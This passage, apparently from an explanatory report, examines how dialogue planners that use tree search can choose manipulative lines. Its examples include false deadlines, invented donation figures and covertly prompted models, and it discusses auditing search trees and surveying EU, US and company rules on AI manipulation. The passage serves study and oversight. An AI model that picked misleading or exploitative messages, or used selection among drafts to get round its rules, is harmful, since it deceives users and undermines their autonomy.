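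A designer could also simulate each line twice, once with an ordinary user and once with a user who knows which claims are unsupported and why the planner chose the line. The planner would keep the lower score:

$$v' = \min(v_{\text{ordinary}},\, v_{\text{informed}})$$

If a false deadline scores 0.60 with the ordinary user and 0.10 with the informed one, its value is the lower score, 0.10. An honest appeal that scores 0.40 and 0.38 has a value of 0.38, so it is chosen instead. This tests whether a line would still persuade someone who knew the tactic behind it, and takes roughly twice the computation. The result would still depend on how realistically a language model imitates someone who has just learned of a trick.

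Disclosure to the real person matters most when the objective is hidden. If SCOPE's users knew that its replies were chosen to keep them writing, they could at least discount them. Knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily stop it, though. In the shopping experiment described earlier, a "Sponsored" label and a warning only slightly reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored product. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes software that goes further than a general label by pointing out manipulative tactics during the conversation. The person can still use the warning at that point, but the software has to recognise the tactic first.

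### Auditing the search

Tree search can make manipulation easier to detect. Unlike a human salesperson, GDP-Zero writes out the alternatives it considers and scores each one. If the operator stores the tree, an auditor can see, for example, that the chatbot sent a misleading message scored 0.41 instead of an honest one scored 0.38. Records from many conversations would show which kinds of message the planner chooses most often, and how much less persuasive the chatbot would be if the operator banned the worst of them.

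An operator would have to change the released code to save the search tree for auditors. A ten-turn conversation produces over 200 simulated lines, too many for people to read across many conversations, and a language model reading them instead may miss the same problems the planner does. The tree also records that a simulated user agreed, but not why. Faster planners produce less simulated dialogue for auditors to read, and SCOPE produces none.

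Random samples can miss harm to a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 20 conversations has a 67% chance of including none of them, and even a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. Auditors should deliberately include people who seem isolated, distressed or unusually trusting, and check whether the planner treats them differently. An auditor can also change only the description of the user, run the search again and compare the lines the planner chooses.

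An audit for manipulation needs to measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one option. In one condition, it had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and its prompt prohibited deception. A control group read information cards. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much the model changed beliefs or behaviour. Both measures are needed because an ineffective attempt still does process harm, and a single subtle tactic may do more damage than a dozen clumsy ones.

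### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the most specific law. Article 5 of its AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

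The ban covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so an operator can't escape it just by showing that nobody told the planner to manipulate people. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. The Commission also says the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, meaning persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

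The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what this field studies. A chatbot that uses a false figure to obtain a $2 donation has manipulated someone on at least two of the philosophical accounts, but probably hasn't caused significant harm. A planner that persuades someone in debt to take out an expensive loan might well have caused such harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, and their definition includes attempts. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation and, like the Act, focuses mainly on outcomes.

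Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, based on methods that Akbulut and colleagues describe. Those experiments tested a prompted model without a planner. If search made the same model more persuasive, the results would understate what an operator could do with it.

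OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It relies instead on limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganised in October 2026, includes honesty and human agency among its main values.

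Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is similar to the test of whether a line would still work if the listener knew why the planner chose it.

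Company rules of this kind apply mainly to what a model writes. An outside planner can request a dozen drafts from a model that follows them, then send the one that best exploits a particular person. Every draft may comply with the rules, and the model may have no information about the selection. Whoever runs the planner is then responsible for the choice.

The United States has no general federal ban on AI manipulation. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, regardless of the technology used. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, and the Commission doesn't have to prove intent. El and Zou argue that the invented silicone case could break this law. Pressure without any false or misleading claim is harder to prosecute because the Commission would have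 to show that it was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

Section 5 also mostly leaves out genuine non-profit organisations, though it covers the commercial firms that raise money for them. If a planner run by the charity itself invented a figure about malaria medicine, a misled donor in the United States would usually have to rely on state law.
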